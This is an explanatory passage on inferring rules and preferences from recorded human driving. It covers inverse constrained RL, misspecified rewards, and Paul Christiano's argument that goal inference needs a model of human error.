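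Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer such rules from behaviour. It usually starts with a known reward and looks for actions that would increase that reward but that people don't take. Suppose the reward is short travel time, and a queue has formed at a motorway exit. A driver could save several minutes by using the hard shoulder, so the model predicts that most drivers will. If none of 200 recorded drivers does, the program infers that the shoulder is forbidden, adds that constraint and compares the new predictions with the recordings.

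Constraint inference makes good use of recordings in which nothing goes wrong, because the absence of a tempting action is evidence that it is forbidden. But if driving on the shoulder saves no time, drivers have no reason to do it, and the recordings provide no evidence about whether it is allowed. Errors in the known reward can also look like constraints. If the reward leaves out a dislike of rough surfaces, the method may infer that a bumpy road is forbidden. If most drivers break the speed limit, the method would recover the speed they treat as the limit instead of the legal one.

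Labels and written rules can fill all these gaps, so a lack of crash data need not prevent a company from building a safe planner. But more recordings of human driving will not improve a collision penalty that an engineer set.

### Christiano's argument about unlimited data

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that inferring goals would remain hard even with perfect data. He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, however rare. The task is to find a reasonable description of what the person wants, and Christiano considers this problem wide open.

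Christiano argues that the most accurate model of a person reproduces that person's mistakes, so a machine that copies it will do only as well as the human. Doing better requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't distinguish them from sensible choices, because a perfect model predicts both equally well, so someone has to supply a model of human error. The usual one is random noise around the best choice, which Christiano thinks is far too simple. He doubts that a realistic one would be any easier to write down than a full description of human behaviour.

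He makes an exception for narrow domains where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is approximately right, and he gives driving from one point to another as an example. That description fits choosing a route well but driving in traffic less well, because companies want their cars to crash less often than people do and so must treat some human driving as error.

A car can drive better than people even if its developers don't have a complete theory of human mistakes. It can pursue the same reward with quicker reactions, sensors that cover all directions and no distractions. If human errors are mostly random, IRL averages them out, leaving the planner with only the preference. Developers also know a good deal about driving errors from sources other than the recordings. Crashes and broken traffic laws are easy to recognise, and people can judge a ride afterwards, when they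 have time to think.

This reply is convincing for lapses but weaker for habits that everyone shares. If people consistently follow too closely because they overestimate their own reactions, a faster and more precise planner will reproduce the short gap more reliably. Basu and colleagues found that passengers preferred a more defensive style than their own, which suggests that what people do differs from what they want in driving too. To correct for this difference, a developer could measure drivers' reaction times separately and include them in the driver model, so that the program does not treat a slow reaction as a preference.
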